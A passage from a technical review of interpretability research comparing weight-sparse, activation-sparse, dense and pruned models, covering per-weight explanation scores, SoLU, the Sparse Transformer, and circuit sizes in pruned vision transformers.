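Removing the Pythia weight adds 33 millionths to the error. With the weight active only at the listed punctuation marks, about 6.9 millionths of that added error remain, so recovery is 1 − 6.9/33 = 0.79. With the weight active everywhere else, about 26.7 millionths remain, so the inverse recovery is 1 − 26.7/33 = 0.19. The score is 0.79, the smaller of 0.79 and 1 − 0.19 = 0.81.

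The coverage limit is essential because a function that always returns true would otherwise get a perfect score, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. The limit also usually holds random guesses to a score of about 0.5 or less, because a function that returns true at random on a share p of tokens recovers about p of the effect and scores about p, and p cannot exceed 0.5.

The inverse adds little to recovery. The error is averaged over tokens, and the test is either true or false on each token, so recovery and inverse add up to about 1 unless attention carries the effect from one token to another. The two add up to about 1 in all three examples, which makes the score nearly the same as recovery. It is mainly the coverage limit that excludes broad tests, and that limit is loose, since a test that is true on 45% of tokens can still pass.

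Recovery can also exceed 1. One weight in Drori's sparse model, which matters on the word "as", has a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim attribute recoveries above 1 to numerical error in weights with tiny effects, but elsewhere they treat negative inverses as evidence of a real, localized effect. Either explanation can be correct, because a weight that helps on "as" and slightly hurts on other words would also give these numbers.

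### How many weights pass

A test written for one text may describe that text better than the weight. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore cut each body of text into 12 slices. They wrote and chose the tests on the first slice, checked them once on the second, and rescored them on the other ten. The robust rate counts only weights whose average score over those ten slices clears the threshold and is reliably above the level expected of an uninterpretable weight.

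| Model | Same text | One new slice | Robust rate over ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. The sparse model's rate is about eight percentage points higher in every column, but the dense model's rate falls so low under stricter testing that the ratio between them grows from 1.6 to 6.4. Scores were also more stable in the sparse models, where 85 to 90% of the variation between weights persisted on new text. Only 47% persisted for Pythia, so about half of the apparent differences between its weights depended on which text the researchers used.

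The drop for OpenAI's model from 35.3% to 15.0% may partly reflect different samples. The reported standard errors of 3.9 and 1.7 percentage points would correspond to samples of about 150 and 440 weights.

The study's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for weights with a single short description. That range does not appear in any of the three columns, and the paper does not explain how it was calculated. The abstract of the ICML version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which are the rates for one new slice. The robust rates are the better summary because a weight cannot pass by doing well on only one slice.

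Rates are higher among weights with larger effects. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights whose removal changes the error by at least 0.0001 are robustly interpretable. The lower overall rates include many weights with much smaller effects, which are harder to test because every score is divided by ΔCE. A measurement error of 0.0000005 shifts recovery by about 0.001 for the "import" weight, but by 0.5 for a weight with a ΔCE of 0.000001.

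This also affects the comparison with dense models, which have very few weights above 0.0001. A dense model can spread one function over many weights, so each weight has little effect on its own. Its low rate shows that single weights are a poor way to explain it, but combinations of weights might still have clear explanations.

The percentages also depend on the model that writes the tests. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, the rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points, and stronger models found more explanations. The order of the four tested models stayed the same, even when they changed the passing score or the number of candidates, so the order is much better established than any one percentage.

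Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count weights of exactly zero as explained, since they do nothing, and conclude that the great majority of a sparse model's parameters have explanations. In a model with 99% of its weights at zero, explaining 15% of the rest raises the explained share from 99% to 99.15%, so nearly all of that share comes from the way the model was trained.

### Is the neuron or the weight the cleaner unit?

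One neuron in OpenAI's model is active mainly on numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the method found a separate test for each. Some weights pick out one-digit numbers, some pick out two-digit or three-digit numbers, and others have broader or different roles. Some of the weights have effects below 0.00001, which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim flag as unreliable, so the division into nine roles is less certain than the neuron's overall response to numbers.

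An input weight multiplies the value in one residual channel, so it can matter only where that channel is nonzero. The weight's test therefore partly describes the channel. The neuron then adds the nine products and passes on a single value. Suppose a one-digit number adds 2 through one weight and a three-digit number adds 2 through another. Later layers receive the same value and cannot distinguish the two cases. If the contributions were 1 and 3 instead, the strength of the activation could indicate how many digits the number has. The study does not report which example is closer to the truth.

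For this neuron, "number" is a good description of the signal later layers receive, while the weights show how the neuron produces it. The case for treating weights as the cleaner unit would be stronger for a polysemantic neuron. For example, a neuron that responds to cats and cars might have one input weight for each. But explaining the inputs separately would not separate the output, because the neuron still sends later layers one mixed signal.

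A neuron in Drori's sparse model shows what a description of the activation alone can miss. It is most active on verbs of speech, such as "announced" and "whispered". Of its 86 nonzero input weights, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim analysed the 20 with the largest effects and grouped them by their tests:

| Tokens that the weights' tests pick out | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Verbs of speech, such as "said" and "shouted" | 6 |
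| Mostly verbs of thought, such as "believed" | 3 |
| "Would" and "could" | 1 |
| Commas and full stops between clauses | 7 |
| Narrower cases, such as "as" and "called out" | 3 |

The weights for verbs of thought lower the neuron's activation, which helps explain why it responds to "said" but not to "thought". Someone who looked only at examples that activate the neuron would not learn that the model actively separates verbs of speech from verbs of thought.

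The grouping depends partly on judgement. The weight for "would" and "could" fails the test by a wide margin, with a recovery of 0.27 and an inverse of 0.73. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim kept its label because it fits the roles of neighbouring weights. The other 66 input weights had effects too small to analyse.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled computer program. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he compares a neuron, or a combination of neurons that represents a feature, to a variable in the program. On this analogy, choosing whether to study neurons or weights is a little like choosing whether to study a program's variables or its instructions. An instruction to add two variables is hard to understand without knowing what the variables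 stand for, and a list of variables does not show how the program computes them.

Even when a network's units are interpretable, the individual weights between them may not be. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a dense one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as direct connections between units that are easier to interpret, such as input tokens, transcoder features and output tokens. The largest connection from the token "IN" to an output makes "utions" more likely, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

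Connections like this arise because thousands of units pass signals through only 256 residual channels. Strengthening a useful connection between two units also changes connections between others that share those channels. Turner and colleagues could remove the 70% of connections with the least effect while raising the error by only 0.01, but that still left roughly 99 million to explain, out of about 331 million that the rewriting had produced. In a dense model, clear labels for the units at both ends of a connection are therefore not enough to show what the connection is for, or whether it has a use at all.

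Sparse training is meant to make the original weights usable units from the start. Other researchers instead split a dense model's weights into learned components, as in Goodfire's *Interpreting LM parameters*.

### What the tests leave out

A test shows when a weight matters but not what it computes. The "import" weight affects predictions after "import" and "from", but the test doesn't show whether the weight makes module names more likely, makes something else less likely, or passes a signal to another neuron. Two weights with opposite effects on the same tokens could get the same test. The abstract's claim that a description identifies what the weight "is used for" is therefore too strong.

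Most of the tests are simple lists of tokens. Some correspond to a concept, such as digits, but others are lists like "th", "ode" and "b", which predict where a weight matters without making it obvious why. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their rates as a lower bound because a richer language for writing tests should explain more weights. That is plausible, but a person might not accept every list that passes the test as an explanation.

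The language limits the results. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit makes a closing quotation mark less likely while a string is still open. The best test that used only the current token scored −0.98, because the same mark can open or close a string. When the test could also use the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Eight tokens would still be too few for a long string, or for the bracket-counting circuit, which averages over everything written so far. Tests on tokens also cannot directly express meanings, such as whether a phrase refers to a person.

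Removing one weight at a time can miss the importance of redundant weights, which are like the six redundant neurons that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama. If two weights can replace each other, removing either one alone would give a small ΔCE, even if removing both made the model fail.

Setting a weight to zero has the same drawback as zero-ablating a node, because it also removes any constant contribution that later layers rely on. The weight then seems to matter at every token, and it may fail its test even if the variation in its contribution has a clear meaning.

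The new slices came from the same kind of text as the first, so the study does not show whether the tests would still work on unusual inputs. It also does not show that explanations of single weights can be combined to explain a whole behaviour. By the robust measure, about 85% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's model and 90% of those from Drori's sparse model have no explanation yet. Explaining a circuit that depends on several weights requires an explanation for each of them.

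## Sparse weights compared with sparse activations

A weight is easier to explain when the units it connects have clear meanings. Restricting connections is one way to get such units. An older way is to restrict how many units can be active at once, while leaving almost all the weights nonzero.

### What each restriction should do

Suppose only eight neurons in a layer can be active on any one token. A concept spread over eight neurons would leave none to represent anything else about that token, so training should favour giving each concept a single neuron. A neuron could still respond to both cats and cars, because the two rarely occur on the same token. To separate them, the layer also has to be wide enough for each to have its own neuron.

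Weight sparsity discourages spreading a concept across many neurons, because a later neuron with few incoming weights can't take input from all of them. It also makes the connections between neurons easier to interpret, which activation sparsity does not. Even if only eight of 8,192 neurons are active on a token, a general description of what one of them does has to account for every earlier neuron that could affect it. Activation sparsity should therefore help more with interpreting individual neurons, while weight sparsity should help more with interpreting how they connect.

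### Softmax linear units and the hidden features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried a soft form of activation sparsity in language models of up to about 50 billion parameters. They replaced the usual activation function in the MLP blocks with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers taking most of the total. The list (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), because the large values suppress the small ones. A concept held in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size.

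The neurons seemed much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Adding layer normalization after the new function removed this loss in performance, and models of every size from one to 64 layers then performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times as large.

To measure interpretability, the researchers looked at 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons was about 35% without SoLU and about 60% with it. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. That is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but the old activation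 function scored about halfway between the other two versions, so part of the gain did not come from SoLU.

The normalization also weakens the result because it rescales each vector to a standard size, including vectors that SoLU has just shrunk. The table shows the calculation for a layer of four neurons.

| | Input | After SoLU | After layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept held in one neuron | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) |
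| Weak concept spread over two | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the largest activation for the spread concept is a tenth of the largest activation for the concentrated concept. Normalization then gives the two vectors the same overall size. The researchers judged neurons by their activations before normalization, where a spread concept is easy to miss, but later layers receive the normalized activations.

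The softmax itself turns out to be partly cosmetic. Its denominator divides the whole vector by one number, and normalization cancels any such division:

LN(x × softmax(x)) = LN(x × eˣ)

The denominator therefore changes the activations that researchers inspect but not what the model computes.

One of the researchers checked for hidden features by sorting about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after normalization than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but the result fits the idea that some features line up with neurons while others persist as small activations across many neurons. Elhage and colleagues saw the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since the models did worse when they could not spread features across neurons and better when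 they could. But they had originally added the normalization to improve training, and it may have done that too.

The researchers later warned that their measure uses the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, which show only whether the neuron has one meaning when it is very active. They came to doubt that this is good evidence about its weaker activations, especially in models designed to make strong activations clean.

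### The Sparse Transformer

A hard limit closes the route that normalization left open, because rescaling an activation of exactly zero still gives zero. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, used such a limit in small language models trained on TinyStories. Each model has five layers and 256 residual channels, and its MLP blocks compute

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

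TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The researchers trained 35 models with seven widths and five settings of K, including no limit. In their main model, each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, 32 times the width of the residual vector, and at most eight can be active on any token.

They scored 100 randomly chosen neurons automatically. For each neuron, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, read the texts that activated it most and wrote a description. Using only that description, the model then judged which of 20 new texts activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would get half right.

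| Model | MLP width relative to residual vector | Active neurons allowed | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dense | 1 | All | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense with the same loss | 4 | All | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense with the same width | 32 | All | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer | 32 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

These comparisons are better controlled than most in this field. The dense model with the same width shows that extra neurons explain only a small part of the gain, and the dense model with the same loss shows that the sparse model isn't easier to describe merely because it predicts text less well. The sparse model's score is about 3.5 times as far above 0.5, the score expected from guessing, as that of the dense model with the same loss.

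The score may still overrate sparse neurons. On average, each is active on about one token in a thousand, so the texts that activate it have little in common with random texts that don't. When a neuron is active on a large share of tokens, the two sets of texts are harder to tell apart, even if the neuron has a single meaning. The test also sampled active examples in proportion to activation strength, which gives little weight to the weak activations where SoLU's hidden features appeared.

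Korznikov and colleagues therefore also showed what 20 random neurons respond to at several levels of activation. They found a specific concept for each neuron, such as loud sounds or the lesson at the end of a story. The lesson neuron still responds to phrases about lessons, such as "She learned that", at a tenth of its peak activation. Another neuron responds at its peak to the colon or dash just before a surprise ("something they had never seen before:"), but at a tenth of its peak it also responds to "it" in "Lily didn't like it". So a hard limit on the number of active neurons doesn't guarantee that a neuron means the same thing at every level of activation.

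### Circuits for single prompts

The researchers next looked for circuits. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns "eat" a probability of 98%. The researchers ranked MLP neurons by their effect on this probability and added them to a circuit until it worked with all other MLP neurons set to zero. Eleven neurons kept 96% of the original probability. Some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", some respond to a hungry character, and some promote "eat" directly. When the researchers forced a neuron that responds to hunger to a strongly negative value, "eat" and "ate" became much less likely, while unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

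They repeated the search on 15 other prompts. With at most 50 neurons each, 15 of the 16 circuits kept at least 95% of the original probability, and the median size was 12 neurons. But removing a circuit did not always prevent the prediction. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", yet the model kept 90% of its original probability when those three were removed. The small circuit is evidently only one of the ways the model can reach that word.

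The limit on active neurons also narrows the search. At most 40 MLP neurons across the five layers are active on any token. If each word of the "eat" prompt is one token, at most 400 of the model's 40,960 MLP neurons are active anywhere in the prompt, and only those need to be searched. Eleven neurons out of 400 is still a small share, but much less striking than 11 out of 40,960.

Korznikov and colleagues report no circuits for their dense models, so it is unclear how much smaller the sparse model's circuits are. Dense models can also have fairly small circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control an ordinary language model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. They conclude that, without any special training, MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE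 features.

### The price of few active neurons

Across their 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues fitted a simple formula for the loss L:

L = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

M is the MLP's width relative to the residual vector, and K is the number of neurons that can be active. For the main model, with M = 32 and K = 8, the formula gives 1.44, close to the measured 1.466. Loss depends more on width than on the number of active neurons, so widening the layer can compensate for a stricter limit on active neurons. Reducing that limit from 64 to eight at the same loss requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide (8^0.4 ≈ 2.3).

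Sparse activations seem to require much less extra compute than sparse weights. The Sparse Transformer's MLP is eight times as wide as that of the dense model with the same loss. It has to compute all 8,192 activations to find the eight largest, but it could then skip the output weights of the others, leaving about four times the dense model's MLP arithmetic. Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as comparable dense ones. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different data and model sizes.

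The formula may not hold far beyond these models. It predicts that loss keeps falling towards zero as width grows, which is impossible for text that isn't perfectly predictable. Wide layers with few active neurons also waste capacity. At a width of 64 with eight active neurons, 22.9% of neurons were dead, compared with 3.5% in the main model. Children's stories contain few concepts, so a model of general text might need far more neurons to give each concept its own.

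### Dictionaries and dense copies of a sparse layer

Researchers can also look for sparse units in a trained model, usually by training an SAE or a transcoder. They normally cannot check whether the features they find are the model's own, but they can in the Sparse Transformer, because each active neuron adds a known vector to the residual channels. Korznikov and colleagues trained both SAEs and transcoders on its middle layer, giving them the correct numbers of total and active features.

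They then compared each neuron's true output vector with the closest learned one. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24. The transcoder also did better in every other setting they tried. Even an SAE of the ideal size can therefore describe a layer's output quite accurately with features that differ from the layer's actual units. This is a reason to build sparse units into the model during training, so that nobody has to guess them afterwards.

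In the second experiment, the researchers did the reverse and trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to copy the output of the sparse layer of 8,192. The copy was close, with a normalized error of 7.8%. They then measured how active each dense neuron was, on average, when a given sparse neuron was active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity linked to a typical sparse neuron, while about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the activity linked to a typical dense one. One dense neuron mixed four unrelated sparse neurons, which respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon".

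The figure of 150 mostly follows from the figure of 20. If 8,192 sparse neurons each use 20 of the 1,024 dense neurons, the average dense neuron is used by 160 sparse ones. The figure of 20 is more informative because it is much smaller than the researchers found with a random baseline. The weights show the same pattern. A dense neuron's weight vectors resembled a weighted average of those of the sparse neurons it mixes, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

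Part of the mixing may come from the measure. Several sparse neurons are active at once, so a dense neuron that copies only one of them will also seem linked to the others that are often active with it. This could also explain why sparse neurons that often occur together seemed to share dense neurons. Results from toy models of superposition suggest that features should instead share units when they rarely occur together.

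The experiment shows that compressing a sparse layer into a narrower dense one produces polysemantic neurons. This supports the view that a dense model is a compressed version of a larger sparse one, but it does not show that ordinary training produces polysemantic neurons in the same way. The dense layer was trained only to copy a layer whose features were already separate, not to predict text.

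### Using both kinds of sparsity

In OpenAI's sparsest models, one weight in a thousand and one activation in four are nonzero. The Sparse Transformer's limit on activations is 256 times stricter, allowing only one MLP neuron in 1,024 to be active.

Restricting connections seems to produce some activation sparsity by itself. Gao and colleagues found that the kurtosis of the residual channels rose as they reduced the number of nonzero weights. They measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest, because the channels are rarely exactly zero. If a share p of the values is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the others are zero, the kurtosis is 1/p, so it is 1 when every value is nonzero and 100 when only one in a hundred is.

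A moderate limit on activations helped these models but a strict one hurt, perhaps because sparse weights and sparse activations interfere with each other. For example, if a neuron has two input channels that are active independently, it gets no input on 56% of tokens when a quarter of channels are active, and on 96% when only 2% are.

Gao and colleagues conclude that weight sparsity allows more units to be active without features becoming polysemantic. That would be an important advantage, because a model with many active units can represent more about each token. But they base this conclusion on comparing loss and circuit size, and circuit size does not directly measure how many meanings a unit has.

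### Is polysemanticity removed or moved?

SoLU shows how a change can clean up the activations that researchers inspect while the same features survive elsewhere. The Sparse Transformer restricts only its MLP neurons, so the residual vector and the attention heads can stay as tangled as before. The connections between neurons may also be tangled, even if the neurons themselves are clean. All 40,960 neurons in the five MLP layers write to the same 256 channels, so their output vectors have to overlap. The about 67 million possible links between the neurons of one MLP layer and those of the next also pass through these channels. This crowding produces links with no useful purpose, like the one from "IN" to "utions" in a dense one-layer model.

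Weight sparsity restricts those connections, but OpenAI's researchers still found nodes with several functions, especially in circuits for harder tasks. They also examined randomly chosen nodes, excluding dead ones, and called them "somewhat interpretable", adding that models this small are unlikely to represent very complex concepts. They published no score for these nodes to compare with the Sparse Transformer's 0.866.

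Some of the complexity may also have moved into the strength of activations. In the test that limited each node to two values, Gao and colleagues used a switch:

output = ℓ if x < (ℓ + r)/2, and r otherwise

They chose the two values ℓ and r for each node from its usual activations, then gradually turned the node's smooth response into a sharp step while training the values. This generally harmed models with fewer nonzero weights more, so reducing the number of nonzero weights, which makes circuits smaller, also seems to make the exact strength of each activation matter more.

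A node can fail this test without being polysemantic, as two easily understood examples show. One node takes three values, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list, and a two-state switch has to merge two of them. Some attention keys grow steadily through the text, which makes a head favour recent tokens. But a node that was 1 for cats and 2 for cars would also fail, so the test cannot distinguish a graded concept from two unrelated ones.

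Simplifying a circuit can also hide superposition. When Gao and colleagues removed the parts of the bracket-counting circuit that seemed redundant, about a fifth of those parts' effect on ordinary code remained unexplained, and that unexplained fifth could contain another concept.

The available results are more consistent with sparsity removing some polysemanticity than with sparsity moving all of it from neurons to weights. The neurons in Korznikov and colleagues' models are easier to describe than those in equally capable dense models, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found robust explanations for more of the individual weights in sparse models than in dense ones. But neither study measured both neurons and weights in the same model, which would be necessary to detect polysemanticity that had moved from one to the other.

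### Why the circuit sizes are not comparable

The Sparse Transformer's median of 12 neurons is not directly comparable to the hundreds or thousands of edges in OpenAI's average circuits, because the numbers measure different things.

| | Gao and colleagues | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One circuit covers | All prompts in a task | One prompt |
| Size counts | Edges | MLP neurons |
| Attention channels | The search must keep those it needs | All keep working and none count |
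| Nodes outside the circuit | Fixed at their average | Set to zero |
| Target | A loss of 0.15 when choosing between two tokens | 95% of the full model's probability for one token |

The choice of unit can reverse the ranking of circuits by size. OpenAI's string-closing circuit has nine edges and two MLP neurons, so its size would be two by Korznikov and colleagues' count. Korznikov and colleagues' circuit for "eat" has 11 neurons, each with 256 incoming and 256 outgoing weights, which makes 5,632 edges if every weight counts as one and attention is excluded. The tasks also differ, so neither count shows which model has the simpler mechanism.

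A shared unit would not be enough for a fair comparison either. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori warns against judging methods only by circuit size and task performance, because a search can find a misleading circuit that is small and performs well. The "mirror" circuit, with its three neurons and almost complete backup, shows that size can also mislead in a model with sparse activations.

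As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of weight sparsity and activation sparsity at equal loss. Barez and colleagues list them as separate training methods in their survey, and Korznikov and colleagues describe weight sparsity as a different approach but don't test it. A fair comparison would require training both kinds of model on the same text to the same loss, along with a dense model and one with both kinds of sparsity. Researchers would also need to score neurons at weak as well as strong activations, and search for circuits with attention included and the same ablation rules for every model. Children's stories would be a practical place to start, because Drori has already trained weight-sparse models on one collection of them and Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 of their models trained on another.

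## Pruned vision transformers have more modular weights but no smaller circuits

Circuit sizes are easier to compare when both models have the same nodes. Weight pruning deletes connections from a trained network but keeps every neuron and channel. Zhang used pruned image classifiers to test whether a network with fewer connections has smaller circuits or just fewer edges in circuits of the same size.

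Most of the experiments used DeiT-III B/16, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It cuts an image into square patches, treats each patch as a token, and predicts the class from one extra token. It has 12 blocks, each with 768 residual channels and 3,072 MLP neurons. Zhang repeated the main comparisons on a related model, DeiT-B.

### Pruning and the finetuned control

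Zhang mainly pruned with Wanda, an existing method that scores the weight w_ij from input channel j to neuron i as

score = |w_ij| × ‖x_j‖

where ‖x_j‖ measures how large the channel's activations are over a set of sample images. For example, a weight of 0.1 on a channel of size 10 scores 1, while a weight of 0.5 on a channel of size 1 scores 0.5. Magnitude pruning, which considers only the weights, would rank these two the other way round. Wanda then removes the lowest-scoring 70% or 90% of each neuron's incoming weights.

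Pruning damages the model, so Zhang trained the pruned model for two more passes through the ImageNet training images while holding the removed weights at zero. This extra training also changes the model, so Zhang gave an unpruned copy the same training for a fair comparison.

| | Original dense model | Finetuned dense model | 70% pruned, then finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% |
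| Average confidence | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| How well important neurons separate a class from the rest (0.5 is chance) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Variance that an SAE explains in the last block | 99.3% | 96.1% | 94.1% |

Finetuning made neurons much worse at separating classes, and pruning slightly reversed this drop. In DeiT-B, pruning made the neurons slightly worse, so it had no consistent effect on them. Most of the SAE's loss of accuracy also came from finetuning. An earlier version of the study lacked the control in the middle column and compared pruned models directly with the original, which makes pruning seem responsible for the neurons' drop.

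Zhang used a second kind of recovery, distillation, which trains the pruned model to reproduce the original model's predictions instead of the correct labels. Distillation needs no separate control, because the original model already matches its own predictions and would have nothing to learn.

### Making the circuits comparable

For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a circuit that makes a single decision, such as whether an image shows a zebra. The method closely followed that of Gao and colleagues, using learned masks and mean ablation. There are 74,160 nodes, but they are coarser in the attention blocks, where one mask covers a head's entire query, key or value. Three further choices make the comparison fairer.

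The first is to train each circuit on the model's own decisions rather than the labels, which matters most for weak models. In a model with 90% of its weights removed, circuits trained on labels separated their class from the rest with 90.4% accuracy, although the full model was only 82.6% accurate.

The second is a limit on layer normalization, which can amplify the few signals left in a circuit until they stand in for many. Zhang's *LayerNorm clamp* divides by

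max(s_full, s_circuit)

where s_full is the standard deviation that the full model computes on the same image, and s_circuit is the circuit's own. If s_full is 3 and s_circuit is 0.1, the clamp divides by 3, so the circuit gets no extra amplification. If s_circuit is 10, it divides by 10.

Always dividing by s_full is simpler, but it made training unstable. Replacing activations with their averages sometimes makes a vector much larger than in the full model, and dividing by a small s_full then leaves it too large for later layers. With this method, nine searches ended with no nodes. The clamp avoids this, but a clamped circuit cannot run alone because it needs the full model to supply s_full.

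The third is to compare circuits that match their models equally well. Zhang measured this with Cohen's κ:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Raw agreement between a circuit and its model would tend to be higher for models that rarely recognize the class. Suppose half the test images show zebras, and a dense model answers "zebra" on 45% of the images and a heavily pruned one on 30%. A useless circuit that always answers "not a zebra" would agree with the dense model on 55% of the images and with the pruned one on 70%, but its κ would be zero for both.

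For each class, Zhang took the lowest κ that any model's circuit had reached, then trimmed every model's circuit to the smallest size that still reached that κ. The average κ was 0.69, which corresponds to agreement on about 85% of images if a model answers yes and no equally often. These circuits are therefore only moderately faithful.

### More modular weights, slightly larger circuits

Zhang measured structural modularity by splitting each MLP block into 12 clusters and calculating how far its n-cut, a measure of the connection weight between clusters, fell below that of shuffled copies. A larger gap means the weights are more modular relative to chance. The table lists this gap and the circuit sizes for each model, where Dense is the original.

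| Model | Modularity gap | Circuit size, in percentage points of all nodes | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.27 | 15.0 | |
| 70% pruned, distilled | 0.55 | Dense + 0.57 | 0.37 to 0.78 |
| 70% pruned, finetuned on labels | 0.54 | Dense + 0.75 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| 90% pruned, distilled | 1.03 | Dense + 0.84 | 0.36 to 1.31 |
| 90% pruned, finetuned on labels | 1.03 | Dense + 0.72 | 0.23 to 1.19 |

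The gap doubled at 70% pruning and nearly quadrupled at 90%, but the change is modest in absolute terms. Averaged over the 12 clusters, the share of a cluster's connection weight leading outside it was 2.3 percentage points lower than chance in the dense model, 4.5 points at 70% pruning and 8.6 points at 90%. Much of the increase comes from the positions of the zeros. When Zhang left the zeros in place and shuffled only the surviving weights, the gaps were 0.33 at 70% pruning and 0.48 at 90%.

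The pruned models' circuits were 4 to 6% larger than the dense model's, which had about 11,100 nodes on average. This is an increase of roughly 420 to 620 nodes. Finetuning explains part of the increase in the models trained on labels, since finetuning the dense model without pruning it enlarged its circuits by 0.24 points. Magnitude pruning of 70% of the weights enlarged the circuits more than Wanda did, by 2.12 points.

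The circuits for different classes did not become more separate either, even though the weights became more modular. In the dense model, 2.66% of nodes belonged to the circuits of at least 90 of the 100 classes. After pruning, this share was 0.16 to 0.45 percentage points higher. Circuits for related classes, such as two birds, overlapped a little more than circuits for unrelated ones, and pruning hardly changed this difference.

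The evidence that the circuits are *larger* is weaker than the evidence that they are not clearly smaller. On 20 classes, Zhang evaluated the distilled models' circuits with and without the clamp, at equal agreement. The circuits were larger than the dense model's by 0.77 points at 70% pruning and 0.29 at 90% with the clamp, but smaller by 0.18 and 2.32 points without it. Both decreases could be due to chance, but the direction of the difference depends on how one treats normalization, so a researcher who ignored the clamp might report a small benefit from pruning.

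The order of the training images also affected the difference in circuit size. When all the images of the class were shown first, the distilled 90% model's circuits were 6.1 points larger than the dense model's. The difference for the same classes was 1.46 points when the images were shuffled.

Pruned models lose more accuracy when random nodes are fixed at their averages, so their larger circuits might also reflect this fragility rather than more complicated computation. Zhang therefore repeated the search, replacing nodes' activations with those from an image of another class instead of their averages. The distilled 70% model still needed 1.09 points more nodes than the dense one, but the difference for the 90% model fell to 0.18 points, which could be chance. Fragility under mean ablation may therefore explain the larger circuits at 90%, but not at 70%.

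The 15.0% figure is not a minimum, because doubling the penalty per node during the search produced dense circuits with the same κ and about seven percentage points fewer nodes than trimming did. Trimming overstated the size of the pruned models' circuits by about as much, so the error affects absolute sizes more than the differences between dense and pruned models.

### Why counting edges gives a different answer

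Measured in number of weights, pruning shrinks the circuits slightly less than it shrinks the whole model. At 70% pruning, the circuits have about 3 times fewer weights than the dense model's circuits, while the whole model has 3.3 times fewer. At 90%, the circuits have about 9 times fewer and the whole model has 10 times fewer. A circuit holds 22.8% of the weights in the dense model, and 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points more of the remaining weights in the pruned models.

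For example, suppose a dense circuit connects 100 nodes in one layer to 100 in the next, which takes 10,000 edges. If pruning removes 90% of the edges at random and the circuit grows to 110 nodes in each layer to compensate, it will have 110 × 110 × 0.1 = 1,210 edges. The circuit then has about an eighth as many edges, but someone studying it has more nodes to explain.

The earlier version of the study reported that circuits had 2.5 times fewer edges at 70% pruning. It described this as the clearest structural benefit but cautioned that it was partly due to the pruned model having fewer edges available. The pruned model's circuits also used 41.6% of the nodes, compared with 29.0% in the dense model, which Zhang attributed to pruning spreading the computation over more units. The revised methods reduced this difference to less than one percentage point. A further test found no such spreading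 at 70% pruning, since eight neurons could identify a class about as well as before pruning.

Fewer edges can still help a reader, because each node then has fewer inputs to check. But neither the node count nor the edge count is enough alone, since the first gives the number of parts to explain and the second gives the number of connections between them. To tell whether pruning simplified a circuit beyond thinning the whole network, one also needs the circuit's share of the surviving weights.

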